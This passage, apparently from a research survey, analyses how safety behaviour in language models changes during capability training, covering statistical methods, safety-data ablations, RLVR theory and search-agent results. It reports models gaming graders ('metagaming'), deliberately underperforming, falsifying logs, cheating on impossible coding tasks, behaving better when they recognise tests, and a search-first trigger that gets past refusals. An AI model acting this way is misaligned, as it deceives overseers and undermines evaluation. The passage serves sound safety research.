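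Testing on more prompts does not reduce the variation between training seeds. Suppose final scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of two points. With one run in each arm, this variation alone gives the difference between the arms a standard error of $2\sqrt{2}\approx 2.8$ points, so the experiment can reliably detect only a gap of about eight points or more. Five runs in each arm reduce the smallest reliably detectable gap to about 3.5 points, or slightly more if the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from so few runs.

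### Showing that nothing changed

Suppose an experimenter tests 200 prompts at each checkpoint and the refusal rate falls from 98% to 97%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −4.1 to +2.1 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the change is not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of four points.

An *equivalence test* can support the claim that nothing important changed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the steps. Before the experiment, the researcher declares a margin, the largest difference that would still count as "the same". Afterwards, the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie within that margin in either direction. Only losses matter when measuring decay, so the researcher can use a non-inferiority test, which requires only that the lower end of the interval stay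 above the negative margin.

With a margin of two points, the experiment with 200 prompts does not show that the loss is smaller than the margin. With 3,000 prompts and the same two scores, the interval runs from −1.8 to −0.2, which does show this. The interval also excludes zero, so the researcher has detected a real loss.

Researchers should set the margin before they see the data, because afterwards they can always choose one that fits. Choosing a good margin is hard, and *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) warns that a claim of equivalence means little if the margin is too wide. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins calculated from the data only as exclusion bounds, which rule out effects above a certain size. It also cautions that small effects within such a bound can add up over repeated rounds. For example, a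 loss of 1.5 points between successive checkpoints would pass a two-point margin every time but total 7.5 points after five intervals. The test should therefore compare each checkpoint with the starting one.

Equivalence also holds only for the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, its self-interest score was within three points of the score after training on correct advice alone, but the same model scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. The experimenter should therefore test a reasoning model with reasoning on and off.

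### Averages that hide a loss

Averaging results over several models can hide decay, because a model that starts with little safety behaviour has little to lose and plenty of room to improve. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) averaged over several models trained with RLVR and found no loss of safety. But on its largest test set, with 1,000 harmful prompts, harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and fell from 62.6% to 38.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The average of these two changes is an improvement of 9.4 points, even though the safer model got worse.

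The rise in the 32B model is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of models and test sets. The model changed little on the other four test sets, but those have only 40 to 178 prompts each, so a loss of the same size could have gone undetected.

Averaging over different measures can also hide a large drop in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dispositions after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18.

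Researchers should report each model and each measure separately, next to its starting score, before averaging anything. With many comparisons, about one in twenty will look significant by chance, so they also need to correct for multiple comparisons. *evalci* includes a correction for this.

### False signals

Even a large and repeatable change in a score may have nothing to do with safety. One possible cause is the chat template, the markers and fixed text that surround a user's message. Cho and colleagues tested every model with a minimal template ending in "Let's think step by step". They had also used it in their RL training, so it was familiar to the trained models but not to the instruction-tuned models they started from. This could have distorted the comparison in either direction. Experimenters can test the first and last checkpoints with both the training template and the model's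 native one. If the loss appears with only one, the template is part of the explanation. A change in answer length can also affect the score. After fine-tuning on correct advice, Kaplan's reasoning model ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of questions, so experimenters should count unfinished answers separately.

Greater capability can also look like decay. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a benchmark that gives full marks only to a harmful answer that is specific and useful. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer is rated from 1 to 5 for specificity, $s$, and convincingness, $c$, and scores $(s+c-2)/8$. Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a successful attack. Suppose a model always complies with a certain request, but its answer improves from $s=c=2$ before capability training to $s=c=4$ afterwards. Its score rises from 0.25 to 0.75, which raises the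 attack success rate. The model has become more dangerous, but its safety behaviour hasn't decayed, because it was just as willing to comply before. Reporting the refusal rate separately from the quality of the answers distinguishes decay from greater capability.

Graders also make mistakes, sometimes very large ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A keyword grader, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, put the attack success rate at 96.0%. A language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria put it at 2.7%. When the team read 50 of one model's answers, 31 only translated the request back into English. A constant error mostly cancels when the same grader scores both checkpoints, but training can change the style of the answers, which can change the error. Experimenters should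 have people label a sample from each checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint it came from. If the judge model changes during the project, they should rescore all the stored answers with the new version.

The last false signal, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can hide decay because the model may then behave better than it otherwise would. Capability training can make this recognition more common. OpenAI found that during capability-focused RL for its reasoning model o3, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compared ten RLVR checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, using the same 444 prompts and eight answers to each, and found that mentions of testing rose about 1.5-fold. The paper also cites work by the interpretability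 company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common among answers that mentioned a test.

If mentions of testing rose as much as they did in o3, and each raised the chance of refusal by the full 18 points, the measured refusal rate would rise by about 3.3 points, enough to hide a real loss of three points. The effect may be smaller, because the prompts that make a model suspect a test are often the ones it would refuse anyway. To account for this, the OLMo study compared answers to the same prompt with and without a mention of testing. A modest gap remained, and it generally grew during RLVR, though the data were noisy.

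Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses cases where it recognises a test without saying so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore also measures how well the model can distinguish test transcripts from real use when directly prompted to do so. If the model gets better at this between checkpoints, a steady refusal rate is weaker evidence that its safety behaviour has persisted.

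## Results when the amount of safety data was varied

Several developers have trained similar models on different amounts of safety data. Most of these experiments measure how much safe behaviour the models learned from the data, because the models had little or none to lose when training began. Tülu 3 is an exception, since its developers published safety scores from before and after an RL stage that contained no safety data.

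### Early experiments on Llama 2 and Tülu 3

While developing Llama 2 in 2023, Meta fine-tuned six copies of the pretrained model with different amounts of safety data. Each copy trained for two epochs on about 0.9 million helpfulness samples, plus anywhere from none to all of about 0.1 million safety samples.

| Share of Meta's safety set | Safety samples (approx.) | Share of all samples |
|---|---|---|
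| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 25% | 25,000 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 5.3% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 10% |

Meta's safety reward model then scored each copy's answers to risky and adversarial prompts. As the amount of safety data increased, the mean score rose greatly and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. Meta looked at these answers because it thought the difficulty in safety lay in a small number of very specific cases, which an average can hide.

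The mean helpfulness score stayed level, which Meta attributed to the model already having plenty of helpfulness data. Needless refusals became more common, but even the copy with all the safety data refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. It refused far more often on 210 borderline prompts that Meta had written to look harmful, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

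This experiment tests how safety behaviour is learned rather than how it decays, because every copy started from the pretrained model and the copy without safety data had no safety training to lose. It may not be evidence about RL either. Meta describes it as varying the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), meaning RL with a reward model trained on people's comparisons, but the procedure Meta says it followed is the one for supervised fine-tuning. The scores are also less independent than they look, because Meta had trained the safety reward model on its own safety comparisons, and that model may have given higher scores to the style of answer that the safety data taught.

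Meta also made a comparison closer to an RL ablation, between two intermediate versions of its chat model, one trained with adversarial prompts in RLHF and one without. The version trained with the prompts had higher safety scores, with fewer answers scoring near zero, and similar helpfulness scores. Meta's recipe included safety demonstrations in SFT, so both versions probably had some safe behaviour before RLHF began. However, Meta compared only the later checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the version without the prompts lost safe behaviour or just didn't gain more.

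In 2024, Lambert and colleagues removed the safety sets from the SFT data for Tülu 3. These sets made up 110,983 of the 939,344 prompts, or 11.8%. The main effect was a fall in the model's average safety score, so the other 828,000 or so prompts did not make up for the missing safety data. This experiment also tests how safety is learned, since SFT starts from a base model.

The later stages are more informative about decay. Preference tuning drew on a pool in which about 15% of the prompts came from the safety sets. The last stage, RLVR, used only maths problems and instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. Lambert and colleagues published the average score on six safety tests after each stage, for three sizes of model:

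| Model | After SFT | After preference tuning | After RLVR | Change during RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | −1.7 |
| 70 billion | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | −0.7 |
| 405 billion | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | +1.2 |

The last column measures decay. Two models got slightly worse and one got slightly better. Preference tuning lowered the scores more, by 2.2 to 5.9 points, even though it included safety data. The study of Olmo 3 found a similar fall during preference tuning. Safety scores can evidently fall even in a stage that includes safety data, since the rest of the training can outweigh that data.

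The RLVR stage is a mild test, though, because training that barely improves its target skills may not change the model enough to disturb anything else. It raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by only 0.7 points, and left its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, unchanged. The largest model is a better test because its MATH score rose by 7.4 points. Its safety score did not fall. But none of the three models had a matching RLVR run with safety data, so it is unclear whether safety data would have raised the scores further. Changes of one or two points could also come from chance differences between runs.

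### Safety data in SFT and in RL

OpenAI's December 2024 work on deliberative alignment separates the contributions of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). To make the SFT examples, OpenAI put the relevant safety policy in the system prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and then deleted the policy from the examples. In RL, a reward model with access to the policies scored the answers to safety prompts.

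The paper's introduction, reprinted with a Chinese translation in *LLMs之o3*, summarises the ablations as showing that training on the reasoning in SFT gives the model "a strong prior" and that RL then refines its reasoning about safety. OpenAI therefore found safety data useful in both stages, whereas Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini checkpoints suggested that RL added little after SFT.

The starting model had seen no safety data, so only a version with safety data in SFT but not in RL could show decay. To measure that decay, OpenAI would also need to have scored this version at the end of SFT. The final scores alone would show only which stages of safety training are worth having.

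### OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits

In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI published a more controlled experiment. Their safety data covers much more than refusals. A language model wrote conversations from descriptions of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

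In one example, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, before an important visitor arrives. The change needs new firmware, and most of the robots are in the middle of a task. The criteria reward a plan that avoids updating the whole fleet, limits any update to a few robots on their chargers, sets conditions for stopping, and states the remaining risk, so a flat refusal would not meet them.

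The team trained several models from the same starting point with the same amount of RL compute. For 95% of that compute, the data was OpenAI's standard RL mixture in every run. Only the remaining 5% differed:

| Run | Remaining 5% of training | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | More of the standard mixture | – |
| Trait model | Conversations on all traits and domains | Better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations |
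| No health or science | Trait conversations from the other domains | Similar gains on health and mental health |
| Health only | Health conversations that reward beneficial behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health |
| Helpfulness control | The trait model's conversations, with a reward for general helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 evaluations |

The trait model scored 0.607 on new conversations that tested seven of the traits, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. It did better on all seven, by 0.14 to 0.24. It also scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher than the baseline on the 53 outside evaluations, which covered areas including deception, cheating on tasks and health advice. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the differences were significant improvements and 3 were significant regressions.

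The baseline model finished with a trait score of 0.406 and the trait model with 0.607. The paper describes this difference between two models as an improvement "from 0.406 to 0.607", which could be mistaken for a change over time. It shows the starting scores only as points on the training curves, without numbers, so the gap of 0.201 cannot be divided into decay in the baseline and improvement in the trait model. The baseline may also have been trained on some safety data, because a standard RL mixture at OpenAI could include it. The experiment shows what an extra 5% of trait data adds to ordinary RL, but it can't show whether ordinary RL weakens good behaviour.

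The two variants with restricted domains test how far the training generalises. The model trained on health conversations alone scored 0.400 on a test of honesty in impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.136 for the baseline, where a higher score means less cheating. It also deceived less in its written reasoning (0.663 against 0.595). Of the 19 evaluations outside health, 14 improved significantly and one worsened significantly. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that this result initially surprised them, although it mirrors the earlier finding that training on bad health advice makes a model misbehave in other areas.

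The size of the coding effect may depend on how researchers measure it. In separate evaluations meant to test whether a monitor can catch bad behaviour, the full trait model cheated on impossible coding tasks 47.3% of the time, compared with 49.7% for the baseline.

The helpfulness control kept the trait conversations and changed only the reward, but nearly all the benefit disappeared. The trait model was significantly better than the baseline on 7 of the same 10 evaluations. An ablation that keeps the safety prompts but replaces the safety reward with a general one may therefore reduce safety as much as one that deletes the prompts. The loss could be greater with openly harmful prompts, since a reward for helpfulness can favour compliance.

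### How much of the gain is real

A model can score better on safety evaluations just by refusing more. The trait model refused 23.9% of prompts on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday chat prompts, compared with 1.5%. To separate refusals from other improvements, Jagadeesh and colleagues rescored 20 evaluations using only the prompts that both models answered. The trait model still did better on 19 of them, by 0.110 on average.

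That average overstates the result, because seven of the 20 evaluations measure traits that the model had trained on. On the other thirteen, the average gain was 0.061. Two of these showed almost no change, a test of scheming (+0.002) and the test of deception in written reasoning (−0.003). Refusals probably account for most of any improvement on those two. On other tests, such as medical questions (+0.078) and deceptive use of tools (+0.072), the model gave better answers as well as refusing more.

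The trait model may also have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 outside evaluations are based on real use of OpenAI's products, so they should be harder to tell from ordinary requests. The trait model did better on 14 of these, so the benefit is not confined to artificial tests. However, the average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 across the other 37. Recognition of tests could explain some of this difference, but the artificial tests may also be harsher and so leave more room for improvement.

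Replacing 5% of the standard data did not reduce capability. The trait model scored 76.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 71.5% for the baseline. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, it scored 30.5% against 23.4%. A seven-point coding gain from conversations about honesty and caution is surprising, even though some of them were about engineering. The error bars in the study's charts reflect the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs, so chance differences between runs may have contributed to this gain and to some of the safety gains.

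### Resistance to harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how easily the better behaviour could be undone. They first instructed each model to act as a careless or misleading medical adviser. Across five health and mental-health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell less than half as far, from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to give careful medical help raised both scores by about the same amount, so the trait model had not become less responsive to instructions in general. The two models had the same amount of RL, so the trait data is the most likely cause of the difference.

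In the second test, the team changed the weights by fine-tuning both the trait model and a model trained without RL to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Fall in the model without RL | Fall in the trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |
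| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |

Both models learned to give worse health advice, as intended. The main difference was that the damage spread less in the trait model. Its scores on the three evaluations outside health fell by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.36 for the other model.

Unlike the comparison of final trait scores, this test measures each model before and after fine-tuning. But some of the extra resistance may come from the trait model's ordinary RL. Fine-tuning the compute-matched baseline on the same medical advice and comparing its losses with the trait model's would have isolated the effect of the trait data.

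Harmful fine-tuning is also a different threat from the absence of safety data. It pushes the model directly towards bad behaviour, which ordinary capability training usually does not aim to do. A model that withstands harmful fine-tuning may therefore also withstand capability training, but this is not guaranteed, because capability training can run for much longer and its reward can select against particular values, such as honesty about failed tests, that the medical advice did not target.

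### What a small share of safety data can do

Safety data's shares in these experiments are not directly comparable, because Meta measured them by samples, Lambert and colleagues by prompts, and Jagadeesh and colleagues by compute. The choice of unit can change the share greatly. In Beam's SFT set, safety data's share of the conversations was nine times its share of the tokens.

Small amounts of safety data have large effects on learning. Meta found that Llama 2 quickly learned to write detailed safe answers from supervised demonstrations, so it stopped collecting them after a few thousand and then relied on RLHF to teach more nuanced responses. In OpenAI's experiment, 5% of the training changed behaviour on dozens of evaluations that did not resemble the training conversations, and health conversations alone produced much of the effect.

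However, the share of safety data does not reliably predict its effect. The same 5% of conversations had almost no effect with a general helpfulness reward, and safety scores fell during Tülu 3's preference tuning even though it used a larger share of safety prompts. The behaviour being rewarded matters at least as much as the amount of safety data. Variety may matter too, as Anthropic found with its safety environments, although the health-only result shows that training on a narrow set can also generalise widely.

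Meta's test of six amounts of safety data comes closest to a dose-response curve. More safety data kept helping across the range, especially with the worst answers, so no small share was obviously enough. OpenAI compared only 5% added trait data with none, so it is unclear whether 1% would have worked nearly as well.

Neither experiment measures how much safety data a model needs to keep safe behaviour it already has. To find that amount, an experimenter could start several runs from one well-behaved checkpoint, give them 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 5% safety data, and look for the smallest share at which the safety score holds steady. This share could be much smaller than the one needed to teach safe behaviour, since a few prompts might be enough to correct a decline as it begins. But those prompts would have to include the kinds of request on which the model first becomes less safe, and a very small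 set could easily miss them.

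## Results when reinforcement learning continued without safety data

Many RL runs on maths, code or web search contain no safety data. Scoring a model's safety before and after such a run shows whether safe behaviour lasts without further safety training. Cho and colleagues made this comparison for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developed a theory of when safety should survive, and concluded that RLVR preserves it. Studies of search agents and of OpenAI's o3 found more worrying changes, mostly in behaviour that simple refusal tests don't measure.

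### When safety should survive, in theory

Cho and colleagues treat each response as following one of a finite number of *paths*, or patterns of reasoning and wording. For a given prompt, path $r$ has a success rate $g(r)$, the chance that it ends in a correct answer, and a safety rate $s(r)$. (This $g$ is different from the reward advantage in the selection equation.) The starting model takes path $r$ with probability $p(r)$. RL looks for new probabilities $q(r)$ that maximise the expected success minus the KL penalty:

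$$F(q)=\sum_r q(r)\,g(r)-\beta\sum_r q(r)\log\frac{q(r)}{p(r)},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. Now define $w(r)=\exp(g(r)/\beta)$, and let $\mathbb{E}[w]$ be its average under the starting model. Since $g(r)=\beta\log w(r)$, the two sums combine into

$$F(q)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}[w]-\beta\sum_r q(r)\log\frac{q(r)}{q^*(r)},\qquad q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,w(r)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $q$ and $q^*$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so $q^*$ is the best possible policy. Training multiplies the probability of each path by $w(r)/\mathbb{E}[w]$, which favours the paths that succeed more often.

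The average safety rate after training is therefore $\mathbb{E}[sw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[sw]=\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[w]+\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)$, the change in safety is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the change in safety, but their proof gives an equality. Safety falls if the more successful paths are less safe, and rises if they are safer. If success and safety are independent, their covariance is zero and safety stays the same however much the model's success improves.

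For example, suppose the starting model takes two paths equally often, and $\beta=0.2$:

| Path | Success $g$ | Safety $s$ | Share before | Weight $w$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 50% | $e^4\approx 54.6$ | 88% |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 50% | $e^2\approx 7.4$ | 12% |

Success rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and safety falls from 0.95 to 0.91. The formula gives the same change in safety, because dividing the covariance (−1.18) by the average weight (31.0) gives −0.038.

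### What the theory leaves out

Like the KL penalty, the theorem covers only training prompts, so in a maths run it describes only the safety of answers to maths problems. Two models that give the same maths answers get the same value of $F$, even if one refuses every request for help with fraud and the other refuses none. Whether training produces the first model or the second depends on how weight changes made for maths affect answers to other prompts. The theory omits this effect because it optimises the answer probabilities for each prompt separately, as if prompts shared no weights.

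Cho and colleagues suggest that success and safety are independent when the reward is zero outside the target tasks. Every path on a harmful prompt then has the same $w$, so the best policy on that prompt is the starting model's. But this argument holds only if the RL mixture includes the harmful prompts. An experimenter could easily test this by adding harmful prompts with a constant reward. No answer would then score above average for GRPO to reinforce, and only the penalty would act on the model's refusals.

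The penalty in the experiments was also very weak. Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter one. With $\beta=0.001$, if one path succeeds just one percentage point more often than another, its relative probability under the optimal policy rises by an extra factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The optimal policy would therefore put nearly all its probability on the most successful paths. Real runs stop long before that, so the models in the experiments almost certainly never reached the end point the formula describes.

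For cases where success and safety are related, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case limit on the change:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[s]\right|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{w}{\mathbb{E}[w]}-1\right)^2\right]}.$$

In the example with two paths, the limit is 0.76, about twenty times the actual change. As $\beta$ shrinks, the limit approaches 1, the most a safety rate can change, so it rules nothing out. The theory helps identify what would make safety fall, but finding out whether it does fall requires an experiment.

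### Cho and colleagues' experiment

The team compared six RLVR models with the models they were trained from, all in the Qwen2.5 family. Five of the RLVR models were trained on maths problems and one on coding tasks. Three were already public, and the team trained the other three. For contrast, the team also tested OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, two public models whose developers had used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate worked reasoning.

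The five test sets contain 1,418 prompts. BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful requests, supplies 1,000 of them. The others cover hate speech (178), physical danger (100), general harmful questions (100) and controversial topics (40). A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark labelled each answer as harmful or not, and a second model scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

Across the six RLVR models, the share of harmful answers fell by 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.041). Across the two SFT models, it rose by 0.25. Harmfulness scores also fell for RLVR, by 0.019, and rose for SFT, by 0.828.

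However, the SFT models also learned far more mathematics. On AIME24, a hard competition exam, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 13.3%. SFT raised this to 60.0% for OpenThinker and 53.3% for s1.1, while RLVR raised it only to 16.7%. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, the RLVR model improved by 0.6 points and the SFT models by at least 10. The 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model lost one point on MATH500 after RLVR. The RLVR runs may have preserved safety partly because they changed the models so little. A fair comparison of the two methods would need runs that produce similar gains in mathematics.

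### The results for each model

The results for individual models differ from the pooled result. This table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after training. The last column weights each test set by its number of prompts.

| Starting model | Further training | BeaverTails | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on maths | 26.1 → 28.2 | 26.0 → 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (GRPO) | 62.6 → 52.6 | 59.8 → 51.0 |
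| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 → 38.0 | 59.8 → 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3 → 14.9 | 14.5 → 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 14.3 → 17.1 | 14.5 → 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 9.9 → 15.7 | 9.8 → 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9 → 27.5 | 9.8 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9 → 50.3 | 9.8 → 44.1 |

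The whole improvement comes from the two runs that started from the weakly aligned Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other four RLVR models all got slightly worse, by an average of 2.4 points, about three times the standard error of that average.

The three runs that started from instruction-tuned models are the most relevant to decay, because those models had already learned to behave safely. Their harmful answers rose by 0.6, 2.3 and 4.0 points. The largest rise was in the safest model, and both graders detected it: on BeaverTails, its mean harmfulness score rose from 1.09 to 1.35. (The graders disagreed about the coding run, where the harmfulness score fell from 1.45 to 1.20 although the share of harmful answers hardly moved.)

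After training with REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO, the maths model's share of harmful answers on BeaverTails fell by about two-fifths, but its harmfulness score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The share is measured with the HarmBench classifier, which counts an answer as harmful only if it is unambiguous and not very short. The drop in that share may therefore reflect vaguer answers rather than more refusals.

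These increases are small compared with the damage from SFT and similar in size to the one- or two-point changes during Tülu 3's RLVR stage. But they followed runs that barely improved the models' mathematics, so they can't show what a run hundreds of times longer would do.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety fell steadily over 200 training steps in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Both models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself checkable problems and learns from solving them. The study also tested an agent that operates a computer and had trained on a curriculum it made itself. The agent avoided clicking on phishing websites before this training but no longer did so afterwards.

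### Reinforcement learning for search

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to use a search engine. They trained the models on ordinary factual questions, using either GRPO or PPO, an older RL algorithm. The models could search Wikipedia or Google several times before answering. The researchers then gave them harmful requests from four public benchmarks. A judge model scored how firmly each model refused and how safe its whole answer and each search query were, with scores rescaled to 0–100.

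The models seemed to lose little of their ability to refuse plain harmful requests. With the Wikipedia search, refusal scores rose after RL from 91.8 to 92.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. With Google, they fell by 4.7 points for Qwen and 1.6 for Llama. The trained Qwen model often turned a harmful request into a harmless search. For example, when asked how to launder money, it refused and then looked up the consequences of money laundering.

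The team then added a trigger that made the model search before it could refuse. In one version, the user told the model to start its response with "I need to search for more information". In another, the team wrote the start of the response for the model. With a trigger, the search-trained Qwen model made three harmful searches in a row, each about a different step of money laundering. The instruction-tuned model made one safe search and stopped.

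The abstract of *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML gives maximum falls of 41.2% in refusal, 66.6% in answer safety and 82.4% in query safety. It also reports that the degradation can emerge within 50 training steps. The full paper gives smaller maximum falls of 23.8%, 31.8% and 69.6%.

The full paper's percentages match the difference between a search-trained model's scores with and without the trigger, so they don't isolate the effect of RL. For example, Llama's refusal score fell from 97.1 to 74.0 when the trigger was added, a drop of 23.8%. The trigger also weakens models that have had no search training. With the trigger, the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B scored 75.3 for refusal and 37.0 for search safety. The version trained with PPO scored between 71 and 81 for refusal and between 22 and 39 for search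 safety, depending on the trigger's wording and the search engine. RL therefore seems to have made this model's searches less safe, but its refusals under the trigger were about as weak as before.

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence of decay because they tested models at several points over 200 steps of GRPO, always with the trigger. As the models answered more factual questions correctly, their searches became less safe. Safety fell further with GRPO than with PPO. The team ran each combination of model, algorithm and search engine with only one seed, but searches became less safe in every combination, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

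A model can have a high refusal score and still act unsafely. In one test, the team began the model's response with a refusal followed by the start of a search. Qwen's refusal score stayed at 92.5, but its search safety score was only 46.0, compared with 72.3 when it responded freely, because it refused in words and then searched for the harmful material anyway. Even without any added text to trigger a search, the search-trained Llama model made harmful queries on 57.1% of requests when it used Google.

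### Why the reward favours harmful queries

No harmful request appeared in the training data, so the reward never directly favoured a harmful search. It did favour searches that find the answer to the question as asked:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct format | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, wrong format | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer, correct format, right answer somewhere in the search results | 0.3 |
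| Wrong answer, correct format, right answer not in the search results | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 0.1 |
| No answer, wrong format | 0 |

RL rewards models for search queries that closely match the question. If the question is who won Mexico's presidential election in 2018, a good query repeats it almost word for word, while a query about a related topic would usually miss the answer and receive less reward. RL also rewards searching again until the model finds the answer. Copying the request and repeating the search are both dangerous when the request is harmful. Instruction tuning had taught the models to respond to harmful requests by searching for safer topics instead. With the trigger, the similarity between Qwen's queries and the harmful requests rose from 0.62 to 0.86, where 1 means the same meaning.

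The team compared the instruction-tuned models' internal activity during harmful and harmless searches and found a direction that separates the two. Pushing Qwen's activity towards the safe end raised its search safety from 36.1 to 64.5. During RL, the models' activity moved towards the harmful end, and by step 200 it was about 2.5 times as far towards that end as at the start. In Qwen, this direction was nearly unrelated to the one that controls refusal, which helps explain why refusals could hold steady while searches became less safe.

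Yang and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a query's internal representation pointed in the harmful direction. They trained only on harmless questions, about a tenth of which produced penalised queries. After 200 steps, search safety under the trigger was 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, slightly higher than the instruction-tuned models' scores of 37.0 and 22.5. Accuracy on factual questions hardly changed. Using a random direction for the penalty did not help.

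This repair changes the reward and needs no safety data in the RL mixture, although the team used harmful requests beforehand to find the direction. Adding 8,000 harmful requests to the training worked about as well as adding none. When the team trained on harmful requests alone, with the penalty but no reward for correct answers, the model stopped searching or sent a meaningless placeholder as its query. The team tested the repair only against the trigger it had used to find the problem, so other attacks might still succeed.

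### Reasoning about graders in o3

Before the capability run in which o3 increasingly mentioned being tested, the model had not been taught to refuse requests or be honest. The run therefore shows what capability rewards alone can teach a model, rather than how taught safety behaviour decays.

OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about how something outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model. In the impossible coding task, for example, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. Metagaming became more common during the run, in both alignment tests and hard engineering tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test about falsifying logs, metagaming rose while reasoning length stayed roughly constant. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often and started using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard"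 for whatever might be judging it.

OpenAI found no case in which the model took on a villainous persona. The model also gave no misaligned answers on tests borrowed from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. Successful cheating on the training tasks remained rare. In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey about the powers it would like and then has to give a safety board a copy. The rate of misaligned actions in this scenario was high throughout, with no significant net change. In many of the other alignment tests, the rate rose or stayed similarly high.

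Later safety training didn't reliably remove either problem:

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Log falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Log falsification fell substantially, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about graders or only stopped writing about them.

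### Siding with the grader

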